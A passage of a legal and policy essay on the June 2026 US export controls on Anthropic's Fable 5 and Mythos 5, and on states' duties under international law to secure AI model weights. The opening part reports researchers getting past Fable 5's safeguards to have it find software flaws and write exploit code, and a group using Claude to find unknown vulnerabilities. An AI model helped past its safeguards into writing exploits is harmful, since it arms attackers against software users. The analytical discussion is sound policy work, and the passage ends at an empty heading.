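In June 2026 the United States restricted foreign access to two models made by an American company, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June, three days after their release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular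 frontier model.

The stated reason for the order was a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

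The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) cites only anonymous sources for another possible motive, that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the same bypass. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

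Anthropic disputed how dangerous the bypass was. It tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the bypass gave attackers almost no new capability.

Commerce eased the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter on 26 June allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 after the department had evaluated "diversion risks". Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the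 controls, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

Nobody in this dispute alleged that Anthropic guarded its model weights badly. Anthropic can still cut off a user who gets past a safeguard, but not a thief who has the weights. Anthropic did not mention weights in its published promises to the government either, though one of those promises, a shared "security and evaluation standard" for the industry, could later cover them.

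A foreign government could still use the episode. Washington thought the risk of a rival's spies using these models was serious enough to cut off users around the world, so it would struggle to argue that a theft of the same models' weights was a purely American problem. An American official might reply that the order proves Washington is willing to police its own developers, so other governments don't need to. That reply is weaker because the order didn't deal with theft.

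The legal argument over the order also suggests that controls on weights are easier to defend than controls on access. Commerce treated a foreigner's remote use of the model as an export. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the weights, and Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call the exchange a release of technology. Giving someone the weights probably is a release of technology.

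Commerce could answer that access amounts to a slow transfer of the model, because a rival who asks enough questions can distil it. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June.

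### Allies who fear losing access

Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers responded to the events of June by calling Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Axios notes that suddenly losing the models also weakened American allies' cyber capabilities.

The British defence institute RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* expects such cut-offs to push governments towards national or open-weight models. It also contrasts the American order with the EU's powers to inspect models, which are set out in a published law. European leaders met Trump and AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at a G7 summit soon afterwards, but RUSI says they did not discuss the order.

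This complaint is in tension with the EU's own security rule, which the Commission began to enforce a month after the models came back. If a European government persuaded Anthropic to keep a copy of its weights in Europe, beyond Washington's reach, that would protect European users from a cut-off but give thieves another data centre to attack. A government that used open-weight models instead would largely avoid both problems.

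### Accusations between Washington and Beijing

American complaints to and about China have mostly concerned copying. On 24 April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats around the world to raise concerns about the "extraction and distillation" of American models, according to a Reuters report summarised in the introduction to *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao). *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distillation in September.

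These complaints concern American developers' losses, and the agencies did not accuse DeepSeek or Moonshot of guarding their own weights poorly. Better security for an American developer's weights would not stop distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that someone copying a model can also buy other people's conversations with it, which is harder for the developer to stop than a direct attack.

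Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had answered the general charge a day before the cable. She called distillation a common technique of uncertain legal status that American companies had used among themselves. She worried more that governments would use security as an excuse to shut others out. That objection applies well to a campaign against copying, where the accuser stands to gain commercially, but it is weaker against a demand that a developer protect its own model from criminals, because such protection takes nothing away from legitimate users.

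China's most pointed complaint about American models came in mid-September from Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. In the journal of China's internet regulator, he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen saw serious risks to China's critical infrastructure but did not claim that anyone had used either model against it.

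Chen's complaint, as Martin reports it, was about what the models can do and who has them. He warned that "some countries and organizations" could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers. Better protection for the weights would not address that, since the Americans would still have the models. Chen also criticised export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good". He wants American developers to open up their technology, so he is not an obvious supporter of demands that they guard it more closely.

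Martin's account mentions no demand that Anthropic or OpenAI secure their weights, and neither Xiao's essay nor China's reported warning of countermeasures is such a demand. Beijing may still have made one, publicly or privately. It has a reason to do so, because Chinese companies did not get the early repairs that American firms received through Project Glasswing.

A Chinese demand would also be awkward for China, because an American negotiator would probably respond by raising a case that Anthropic described days before Chen's article. Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search for software flaws and had found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. It identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. They were using a model that Anthropic runs, though, not stolen weights, and Anthropic's account doesn't show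 that the Chinese state directed them.

The threat in the exchange came from China and was more about trade in AI than security. Martindale reported on 18 September that Beijing had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. In international law, a countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that is permitted in response to another state's breach, but governments also use the word loosely for any retaliation. A Chinese ban on an American product, for example, might be lawful even if the United States had breached no obligation.

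After a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A state could use such a channel to warn that someone had stolen a model from one of its developers. But it would have to admit to its main rival that the developer had failed to protect the model, and it might reveal how it had detected the theft. It would also have to decide whether the rival was the thief.

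## Does international law oblige a state to secure its developers' weights?

No international court has ruled on a theft of model weights. A complaining state would have to rely on due diligence, the general duty of every state to take reasonable measures against harm to other states arising from its territory. Due diligence probably doesn't currently require a government to make its developers secure their weights. It is more likely to require a government to act once it knows about a particular theft or attack.

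### Where the duty comes from

The duty to prevent environmental harm across borders goes back to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, had damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes such damage in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence for it is clear and convincing. A private company ran the smelter, but the tribunal held that Canada had to make sure the company complied.

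The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and dozens of sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, never established who laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. The Court said a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

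*Pulp Mills* (2010) was a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over mills on a river they share. The International Court of Justice said that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment, and must enforce its rules with some vigilance. Uruguay lost on procedure because it had not informed Argentina in time, but the Court did not find that Uruguay had failed to protect the river.

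The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, tried to turn such rulings into general rules in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles would require a state to take "all appropriate measures" against significant harm to other states from lawful but dangerous activities. They are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of them (Pemmaraju, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2023). But they carry weight as evidence of customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe the law requires it.

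The fullest recent account of due diligence is the ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion was unanimous but not binding, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* explains. The text published by the United Nations describes a duty of conduct, which means a state must do what it reasonably can but doesn't have to succeed. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) notes another conclusion that matters for AI, that a state may breach its obligations by regulating private companies inadequately.

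### Harm, capacity and reasonable measures

In the invented case, state A hosts developer L, whose weight security is at level 3, and state B complains. B would have to show that significant harm was foreseeable, that A knew or should have known of the risk, that A was able to act, and that A did not take reasonable measures. A theft alone would not prove any of these four points.

Harm is the easiest part for B to show. The International Law Commission treats even a low probability of disaster as sufficient risk. In the invented case, the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster is 0.5% (5% × 10%), which plausibly qualifies. A very small chance of lesser harm does not qualify, so B could not complain about every model that might help a fraudster. B would also have trouble making its case if thieves could download an equally dangerous model, since L's security would then make little difference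 to the harm.

Capacity is not much of an obstacle for a rich host state either. In June 2026 the US government took three days to restrict who could use Anthropic's newest models, so it can act on a developer when it wants to.

A government cannot excuse itself by pointing to gaps in its own law. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States complained that Britain had let a British shipyard supply a warship to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The tribunal criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to change laws that were too weak. However, the ICJ expects less of a poor state than of a rich one, which could matter for a small country whose data centre holds a copy of L's weights.

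The ICJ looks for legislation, administrative procedures and a way to enforce them when it judges whether a state has taken reasonable measures. A would not have to guard L's servers itself. In a June draft of its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) wrote that, where private companies run the dangerous activity, the state's job is to set up a regulatory framework and apply it. Switzerland accepted responsibility in 1986 for not having regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately, after pollution from the chemical company Sandoz reached the Rhine. A would be in a similar position if it left weight security entirely to L. If A's regulator had approved L's security plan and inspected its sites, A would have a good defence even if a thief stole the weights.

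It is much harder to say how much security A must demand. The ICJ expects states to use readily available technology and treats cost as relevant. That favours controls developers already have, such as two-person approval for access to the weights, over RAND's level 5, which no developer has reached.

The Court also said that non-binding standards and recommended technical practices can help define due diligence. B could cite the European Commission's code of practice, but the code lets each developer specify which attackers it intends to stop. RAND's scale is more precise, but it comes from a private research organisation and no group of states has adopted it as a legal standard.

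It is also not enough for A to answer that L is as careful as its competitors, because the whole industry may be careless. The International Law Commission ties the required care to the degree of hazard, and expects much more of states that host "ultra-hazardous" activities. A tribunal that accepted all this could reasonably treat level 3 as the minimum for a model that might help kill thousands of people, but it would have little basis for demanding level 5.

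### Whether public warnings give the host state knowledge

A state can have actual knowledge of a danger, for example from a victim's report or its own spies. It can also have constructive knowledge, meaning the law treats it as knowing what it should have known. *The responsibility to inspect*, from the Indian think tank ORF, calls a state's obligation relatively clear when it has actual knowledge and "thornier" when it has only constructive knowledge.

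Published assessments of a state's AI developers surely give it some knowledge of the risk of theft. Anthropic has admitted that it could not stop the strongest attackers, so an American official could not credibly claim to be unaware that a foreign state might steal a model.

The Financial Times report on OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be enough to put the American government on notice under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles. The Commission considers what a "properly informed observer" would have known, and expects states to look for dangerous activities on their territory. The ICJ adds that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible signs of a risk. The report is open to dispute, but that is a reason for the American government to inspect the companies, which it can do far more easily than a foreign government.

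*Corfu Channel* requires more specific knowledge. The Court refused to assume that Albania knew of the mines merely because it controlled the waters. It let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, from which it inferred that Albania knew about one particular minefield. A report that L's defences are weak is more like a report that a coast is badly patrolled. It helps B argue that A should have regulated a risk, but it doesn't show that A knew of any theft.

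B can sometimes supply the missing knowledge. If its intelligence service learns that a group plans to steal from L, B can send A a diplomatic note naming the target, which gives A actual knowledge of the threat. Such a warning can be very effective, as the outside tip to Anthropic was in April 2026. A still needs a fair chance to respond, so a theft the morning after the note would be weak evidence that A had failed in its duty.

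If public warnings count against the host state, a government might prefer its developers to publish less. The "ought to have known" test only reduces that incentive, because with less published, B would still find it harder to prove what A should have known.

### The host state is the victim of the theft

Suppose a thief in state C breaks into the network of L, a developer in state A, copies the weights, and runs them on servers in state D to attack hospitals in state B. Under the *Corfu Channel* rule, B's strongest complaints are against C and D, if they knew what was happening, because the thief used their territory. B has a weaker complaint against A, whose only connection to the attack is that the stolen weights came from a company there.

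To show that A has an obligation, B has to argue that keeping such a model under weak protection is itself a dangerous activity. The 2001 articles give this some support, since under them an outside event can make a safe activity dangerous. The International Law Commission gives the example of a sound reservoir weakened by an earthquake. But theft differs from an earthquake because it leads to an attack on B only if someone decides to steal the model and someone decides to use it against B.

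The *Alabama* case is a better precedent for B in one respect. The ship did its damage at sea, far from the British yard that built it, and the tribunal still held Britain responsible, so distance between the host state and the harm does not defeat a claim. However, the ship's builders supplied it to people who meant to fight with it, rather than losing it to thieves, and the tribunal applied special rules on neutrality that Britain and the United States had agreed on for the arbitration. States have also written separate treaties about guarding nuclear material, which suggests that they did not want to rely on the general duty alone.

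A's position changes if the thief rents servers in A to run the stolen model against B, because the attack then uses A's territory and A must act once it knows. The same duty would apply if the attacker had downloaded the model legally, so it doesn't depend on how well L guarded its weights.

### Harm through physical consequences

The 2001 articles cover only activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission chose this limit mainly to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy, but its own example counts against B. The Commission says the articles cover a stockpile of weapons because the weapons might explode by accident, and that their possible use in a war is not a consequence of storing them.

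Weights on a disk are dangerous because of what a person might do with them, not because they could explode, and the example leaves out that kind of danger. The June draft of the commentary was even less favourable to B because it required that the harm not flow from "an intervening policy decision". The final text omits those words but keeps the example.

B could reply that a power cut or an engineered disease is physical enough. The harm is, but the Commission also wanted the activity itself to have a physical quality that causes the harm, as when fumes kill crops. The Court's climate opinion doesn't solve this problem, because the preventive duty it describes protects the environment. Applying that duty to an attack on a hospital's computers would be a stretch.

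### What governments accept about cyberspace

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, written by independent experts at the invitation of CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO. According to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, the experts unanimously agreed that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for cyber operations that violate international law. ORF reports that they disagreed about whether a state has to prevent such operations or only react to them.

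CCDCOE concludes that due diligence does not include a duty of prevention. On that view, B's complaint about L fails because securing weights is a preventive measure.

Governments disagree about whether cyber due diligence is a binding duty. A 2024 version of CCDCOE's *Due diligence* lists twelve states that accept it as binding, including France, Germany and Japan. The British government has questioned it. The list is not exhaustive, but it includes neither the United States nor China, so the states that most clearly accept the duty host few of the leading developers. France, the home of Mistral AI, is the main exception. Even governments that accept the duty are cautious about it. Australia said in 2020, in a statement that CCDCOE quotes, that it may be unreasonable or impossible to expect a state to prevent all malicious activity.

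Some scholars think this dispute matters less than it seems, because older duties to protect other states already apply online. If they are right, B can rely on *Corfu Channel* and the duty to prevent harm, but it must still explain why a state whose developer's weights were stolen should be responsible for what the thief does.

### The case for a stronger duty

Human rights law offers B another route. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI because it might wipe out humanity. They are worried about people losing control of an AI rather than about theft, but the argument can be adapted:

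1. When a threat is serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective prevention. This is the precautionary principle.
2. The principle covers dangerous technology as well as the environment.
3. The right to life obliges a state to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
4. That obligation extends to people abroad whom an activity on the state's territory endangers.
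5. A state must therefore regulate AI developers whose models could threaten lives.

This route avoids several of B's difficulties. The right to life covers threats of many kinds, so B doesn't need to show the kind of physical link that the 2001 articles require. The right also covers security. Druzin and colleagues cite a European Court of Human Rights case that requires rules for the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities. The court has applied this duty to a waste site and a reservoir, although both rulings came after a disaster.

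A legal duty would also make a practical difference. In the invented case, self-interest alone would leave the weights badly protected, because better security costs slightly more than it would save L and A together. A duty to take foreign lives and property into account could give A enough reason to protect the weights better.

The argument is weakest at its second and fourth steps. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a World Trade Organization panel that found in 2006 no authoritative ruling that precaution is a general principle of international law, and a scholar who confines it to the environment. The International Court of Justice did make precaution part of due diligence in 2025, but again for environmental harm.

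Druzin and colleagues rely on an Inter-American Court opinion about environmental damage to extend a state's duty to people abroad. The United States is not a party to that court's founding convention, and it has long disputed that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights protects people outside its territory. China has signed the UN treaty but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is customary law and binds every state. That is a good argument that every state must respect the right, but it doesn't settle whether a state owes it to people on another continent.

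### The case against

Open-weight models, which Washington and Beijing both favour, raise the most serious objection to such a duty. It would be odd for international law to oblige A to prevent the theft of weights that L was free to publish. B could argue that the duty covers only models too dangerous to publish, but states have not agreed which models those are.

State practice also gives B little help. The EU's rule on protecting weights is market regulation, and the American security conditions on chip exports are terms of sale. A customary rule requires governments to act in the belief that international law obliges them, and neither example shows that belief.

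The comparison with climate change is also weak. The ICJ called its standard "stringent" because the science had "indisputably established" the risk. Experts have reached no similar agreement on how likely a stolen model is to cause a catastrophe. The case against a stronger duty is more convincing as a description of present law. Druzin and colleagues' argument is stronger as a proposal for changing the law, particularly if models become more dangerous without becoming better protected.

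### How far the duty reaches today

B's chances depend heavily on what it accuses A of failing to do.

| A's failure | Would it breach due diligence? | B's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A knows that someone is using servers in A to attack B with a stolen model, and does nothing | Probably | Some governments deny that cyber due diligence is binding |
| A learns that someone has stolen L's weights and will probably use them against B, and doesn't warn B | Possibly | The mines that Albania should have warned about were in its own waters |
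| A has no security rules for L, which cannot stop ordinary criminals | Possibly, but the claim is weak | A general duty to prevent this kind of harm is not established |
| A lets L operate although the strongest spy agencies could rob it | No | No developer can reliably stop them |

The claim about a failure to warn deserves more attention than it gets. Albania's breach in *Corfu Channel* was a failure to warn, and giving a warning is far easier than rebuilding L's defences. The ICJ also lists notifying and consulting other states among the elements of due diligence. With a prompt warning, B could repair its software before an attack.

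B can also ask to be consulted about the risk. The 2001 articles give states at risk from a dangerous activity a right to discuss with the host state how to manage that risk, but the International Law Commission says they have no veto. B could therefore press A to explain how it supervises L, but it could not demand that L stop work.

B would probably never get a ruling on these questions against the United States or China. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states consent, and neither country has given general consent to its jurisdiction. Without a ruling, B would have to judge for itself whether A had broken the law. Taking countermeasures on that basis would be risky, because they are lawful only if A did commit a breach.

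## What pressure could a complaining state lawfully apply?

State B, worried about developer L's security, may ask for better protection, complain in public and close its market to L, unless a treaty with state A forbids it. Before a theft, B would struggle to justify anything stronger. It could lawfully disregard an obligation to A only in response to a breach by A, which B probably cannot show, or in an emergency more pressing than this one. An attack on L's data centre would be illegal on nearly every reading of the law.

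| B's response | Legal test | Does B pass before a theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Private request or offer of help | None, but work inside A needs A's consent | Yes |
| Public criticism | No threat of force | Yes |
| Retorsion, such as closing B's market to L | No treaty commitment to the contrary | Usually |
| Countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty | A prior breach by A | Probably not |
| Plea of necessity | Grave and imminent peril, and no other way to meet it | Almost certainly not |
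| Force | An armed attack or, on a wider view, an imminent one | No |

### Requests, offers and criticism

B can start with a private note asking A to make sure L reaches level 4. No rule of international law restricts such a request, and A is free to refuse it. In the invented case, B can also offer the $20 million a year that would make better security worthwhile for L and A.

B could also lend engineers to test L's defences. Breaking into L's network without A's consent might violate A's rights. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), consent removes that problem, but only for what A agreed to. B would also need L's permission, because A's criminal law probably forbids unauthorised access.

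A might distrust the offer. Wu, in a note in the Harvard International Law Journal, warns of "paternalistic interference", meaning peaceful meddling that is supposedly for another state's good but often hides self-interest. Wu accepts that conventional doctrine allows much of this interference, but wants it scrutinized more strictly. An example would be engineers who learned how to steal from L while helping to protect it, though A can avoid this risk by declining the offer.

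Public criticism is lawful too. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, its 1986 judgment on American action against Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice declined to read even a friendship treaty as a ban on every unfriendly act. B should keep its criticism general, because the details of a flaw would help thieves. B may not threaten to bomb L's data centre if nothing changes, because the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as force itself.

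### Closing B's market to L

If A ignores the complaint, B can use retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. The International Law Commission's commentary, *Countermeasures*, gives embargoes, limits on diplomatic contacts and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. B only has to check that the act breaks no promise it has made to A, and does not have to show that A did anything wrong.

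In the Nicaragua case, the Court said that a state need not keep up a trade relationship longer than it wishes, unless a treaty or another legal obligation requires it. The United States had signed such a treaty with Nicaragua in 1956, and the Court found that some American economic measures undermined it.

B's lawyers would therefore begin with its trade agreements. If A and B both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), B may have promised to admit foreign computer services on equal terms. B could invoke the exception for essential security interests, but in 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine ruled that a government is not the sole judge of whether that exception applies. B would be safest applying the same rule to every developer, including its own, as the EU does. A ban on L would be hardest to defend if a developer in B sold a similar model with similar security.

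A ban might persuade L to improve its security if L earns more in B's market than the net $260 million a year that better security would cost.

B could also restrict what L buys. An essay in Just Security proposes that Washington escalate in phases against Chinese companies that distil American models. The tools include the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, and new financial sanctions. The essay is about copying, but B could use similar tools in response to weak security. Freezing L's assets needs more care than refusing to trade, because an investment treaty between A and B may protect those assets.

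### When pressure becomes intervention

Pressure that breaks no treaty may still violate the rule against intervention. The Court said in the Nicaragua case that one state may not use coercion to influence matters that another has the right to decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. To prove a violation, A would have to show both that B coerced it and that L's security was a matter A had the right to decide freely.

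The Court called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but never defined it. *Revisiting Coercion* (2023), a blog post, points out that governments and scholars have not agreed on a definition since. In that case, the United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar imports and then imposed a trade embargo, and the Court did not consider this a breach of the rule against intervention. If a full embargo on a small country was not prohibited intervention, a ban on one company's products probably isn't either.

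Milanovic (2023), in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, objects to narrowing the idea of coercion, for instance by leaving out economic measures, just to excuse pressure that seems justified. He would instead ask whether the matter was the target state's to decide. On his account, coercing a state to meet an existing legal obligation is generally not prohibited intervention, although it may break some other rule.

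The Nicaragua judgment gives A a good argument that L's security is A's own affair. The International Court of Justice held that a state's domestic policies fall within its exclusive jurisdiction unless they violate an international obligation. It also dismissed American complaints about Nicaragua's military build-up, because no rule limits a state's armaments without that state's agreement. A can argue that if it may stockpile missiles without asking B, it need not ask B about a private company's computer security either. The comparison is imperfect, since B objects to how L guards the model and not to the model itself. But B can defeat A's argument only by showing that A owes it a duty, and the duty of due diligence probably does not yet cover weight security in general.

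Whether B's demand counts as intervention also depends on how B frames it. If B tells L to reach level 4 or leave B's market, L faces a commercial choice and A need not change any law. The rule against intervention protects states, not companies. If B instead tells A to pass a security law or lose all trade with B, it is trying to dictate A's legislation. That is much closer to intervention, even though B wants the same protection for the model weights in both cases.

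### Countermeasures

Suppose the market ban fails, and B considers suspending a treaty that lets A's airlines land at its airports. That would normally be a breach of the treaty. It would be lawful as a countermeasure if B met these conditions from the 2001 articles on state responsibility:

- A has already committed a breach that injured B.
- B is trying to make A comply, not to punish it.
- B has called on A to comply, given notice of the measure and offered to negotiate, though urgent measures need not wait for the notice and the offer.
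- The measure is in proportion to the injury.
- B can reverse the measure as far as possible, and ends it once A complies.
- The measure involves no force and leaves fundamental human rights intact.

Suspending landing rights could satisfy the procedural conditions, since B can write letters, offer talks and let the airlines back in later. The prior breach, which the commentary calls a "fundamental prerequisite", is harder to establish. If A had no duty to secure L's weights, B's suspension of the treaty would be the only breach. An honest mistake about A's duty would not excuse B, because a state that judges such questions for itself does so at its own risk. A could then take countermeasures against B.

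Even if A has a duty to prevent stolen models from harming B, B could take countermeasures only after the harm occurred. Under Article 14 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The International Court of Justice applied the same idea in 2007, when it held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if a genocide takes place.

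B's best reply is that A has a separate duty to regulate dangerous companies and is in breach from the day it fails to do so. The Court's 2025 climate opinion gives this some support, but only for harm to the environment.

B would also have trouble showing that a countermeasure was proportionate, because its expected loss of $200 million a year is only a forecast, and the articles require a countermeasure to be proportionate to the injury a state has suffered. Even a state that has been injured can respond disproportionately. When Hungary abandoned a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube, and the Court ruled in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate.

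According to *Countermeasures*, a measure is more likely to be proportionate if it suspends the same obligation that the other state broke, or a closely related one. That is hard to do here because the most closely related obligation might be a treaty commitment to exchange warnings about cyber attacks, and suspending it would make it easier to steal from L.

B would be in a stronger position after a theft if the thieves attacked it from servers in A and A breached its duty by ignoring them. B could then suspend landing rights until A shut the servers down. B might also demand a guarantee against repetition, but because the breach would concern the servers, B would struggle to use that guarantee to demand better security at L.

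### The plea of necessity

Necessity is attractive to B because it does not require A to have done anything wrong. Article 25 of the 2001 articles lets a state break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of A or of the international community, and B cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation.

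Protecting people from an engineered disease is an essential interest, and the peril would be grave, but it would not be imminent, because the chance of a disaster on the invented figures is one in 200 each year. Hungary pleaded necessity when it abandoned the dam, citing risks to the environment and drinking water. The Court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to come, but found the risks Hungary cited too uncertain.

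The Court also found that Hungary had other ways to deal with the dangers. B does too, since it can repair its own software or help pay for better security at L. B may also have contributed to the danger, if its own spies account for part of the theft risk.

The plea would be most convincing if B had only hours to act. Suppose B's intelligence service sees a terrorist group copying L's weights through a server in A, A's officials do not answer, and B's technicians can stop the copying by briefly breaking into the server. B would have an arguable case, although the peril might not be imminent enough, because the group would still have to use the model against B.

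### Sabotage below the level of force

B might prefer to disrupt L's systems or corrupt its data in secret. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine such operations against Chinese AI projects. They conclude that a rival's AI research is very unlikely to amount to an armed attack and in most cases isn't prohibited intervention either, so it gives the United States no right of self-defence and usually no ground for countermeasures.

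However, Corn and Jensen find no general ban on cyber sabotage. They think a carefully limited operation could be lawful without special justification, as long as it stays below the level of a use of force and does not coerce. They say they are not recommending such an operation.

Their second proviso is awkward for B, because B wants to change what A and L do. If B tells A that the disruption will continue until L's security improves, that demand is backed by harm and looks like extortion. If B says nothing, the operation looks less coercive, but A never learns what would end it. The operation may still be unlawful, because some lawyers think one state can coerce another without demanding anything, by taking control of a choice away from it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on threats of sabotage, which would raise the same legal problem.

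Governments also disagree about whether breaking into a foreign network is illegal in itself, as *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes. France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access by a state as a violation of sovereignty. Most Western governments look for physical damage, a loss of function or interference with the work of government. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

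If B broke into L's network only to repair a flaw, France would therefore have to call the intrusion illegal, while Britain probably would not. Shutting down L's servers would be illegal under the middle view too, because the servers would stop working.

### Copying the weights as espionage

B might also steal L's weights itself, either to have the model or to prove that it can be stolen. *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?* restates the traditional view that spying breaks the target country's law but not international law. Copying weights fits that view well, since the developer's own model keeps running and nobody forces its government to do anything.

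The legal position that lets American spies enter foreign networks also leaves the United States without a clear basis for calling the theft of American model weights unlawful. In 2015 hackers copied the background-check records of more than 21 million people from a US government agency. American officials suspected China, yet a former head of the CIA and the NSA called the theft "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki thinks a government would find it harder to dismiss a theft of model weights, because the thief gains the capability itself and not just information about it.

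Kurosaki expects customary law to move towards the stricter view, and cites Austria, which in 2024 described cyber espionage against industry as a breach of sovereignty. That may happen, but the countries with the strongest spy agencies have good reason to resist, and a customary rule is hard to establish without their support.

If the stricter view prevails, L's weak security will not excuse B. The copying would not qualify as a countermeasure, because A committed no breach and B could never show that it had undone the copying. A plea of necessity would also fail, because a second copy held by B would give thieves another target. A break-in that took nothing and ended with a confidential report to A would do less harm, but B would still need an invitation, as the researchers who broke into OpenAI had through a bug-hunting programme.

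### Force and self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Bombing L's data centre would count as force. Governments including Australia, France and the United States judge cyber operations mainly by their consequences, according to the International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026). A cyber operation that set the data centre on fire would therefore probably count too.

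Force is lawful if the target state consents, if the UN Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence. The Council can act on a "threat to the peace" before any attack. But the United States, China and France each have a veto, so the Council would not authorise force against any of them.

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Naderi (2026) reads those words strictly and concludes that pre-emptive force is incompatible with the present legal order. A wider reading, which goes back to the *Caroline* incident of 1837, also allows force against an imminent attack. British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat, because it was supplying rebels in Canada. According to the legal magazine Justice (2026), lawyers took two conditions from the incident: the defending state must have no alternative, and its response must go no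 further than the danger requires.

B fails on either reading. Nobody has attacked it, and it cannot say who would. Someone would have to steal the model, target B, and then do enough damage to amount to an armed attack. L itself has no plan to harm anyone. If a rival's deliberate pursuit of powerful AI is not an imminent attack, as Corn and Jensen argue, a company's failure to guard its model is even further from being one.

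International law regulates the start and conduct of war but has few rules on preparations for it, including the development of military AI. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, considers this gap a defect and wants rules for that earlier stage, perhaps through a treaty. Such rules might give B a stronger legal complaint, but not a right to bomb.

### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

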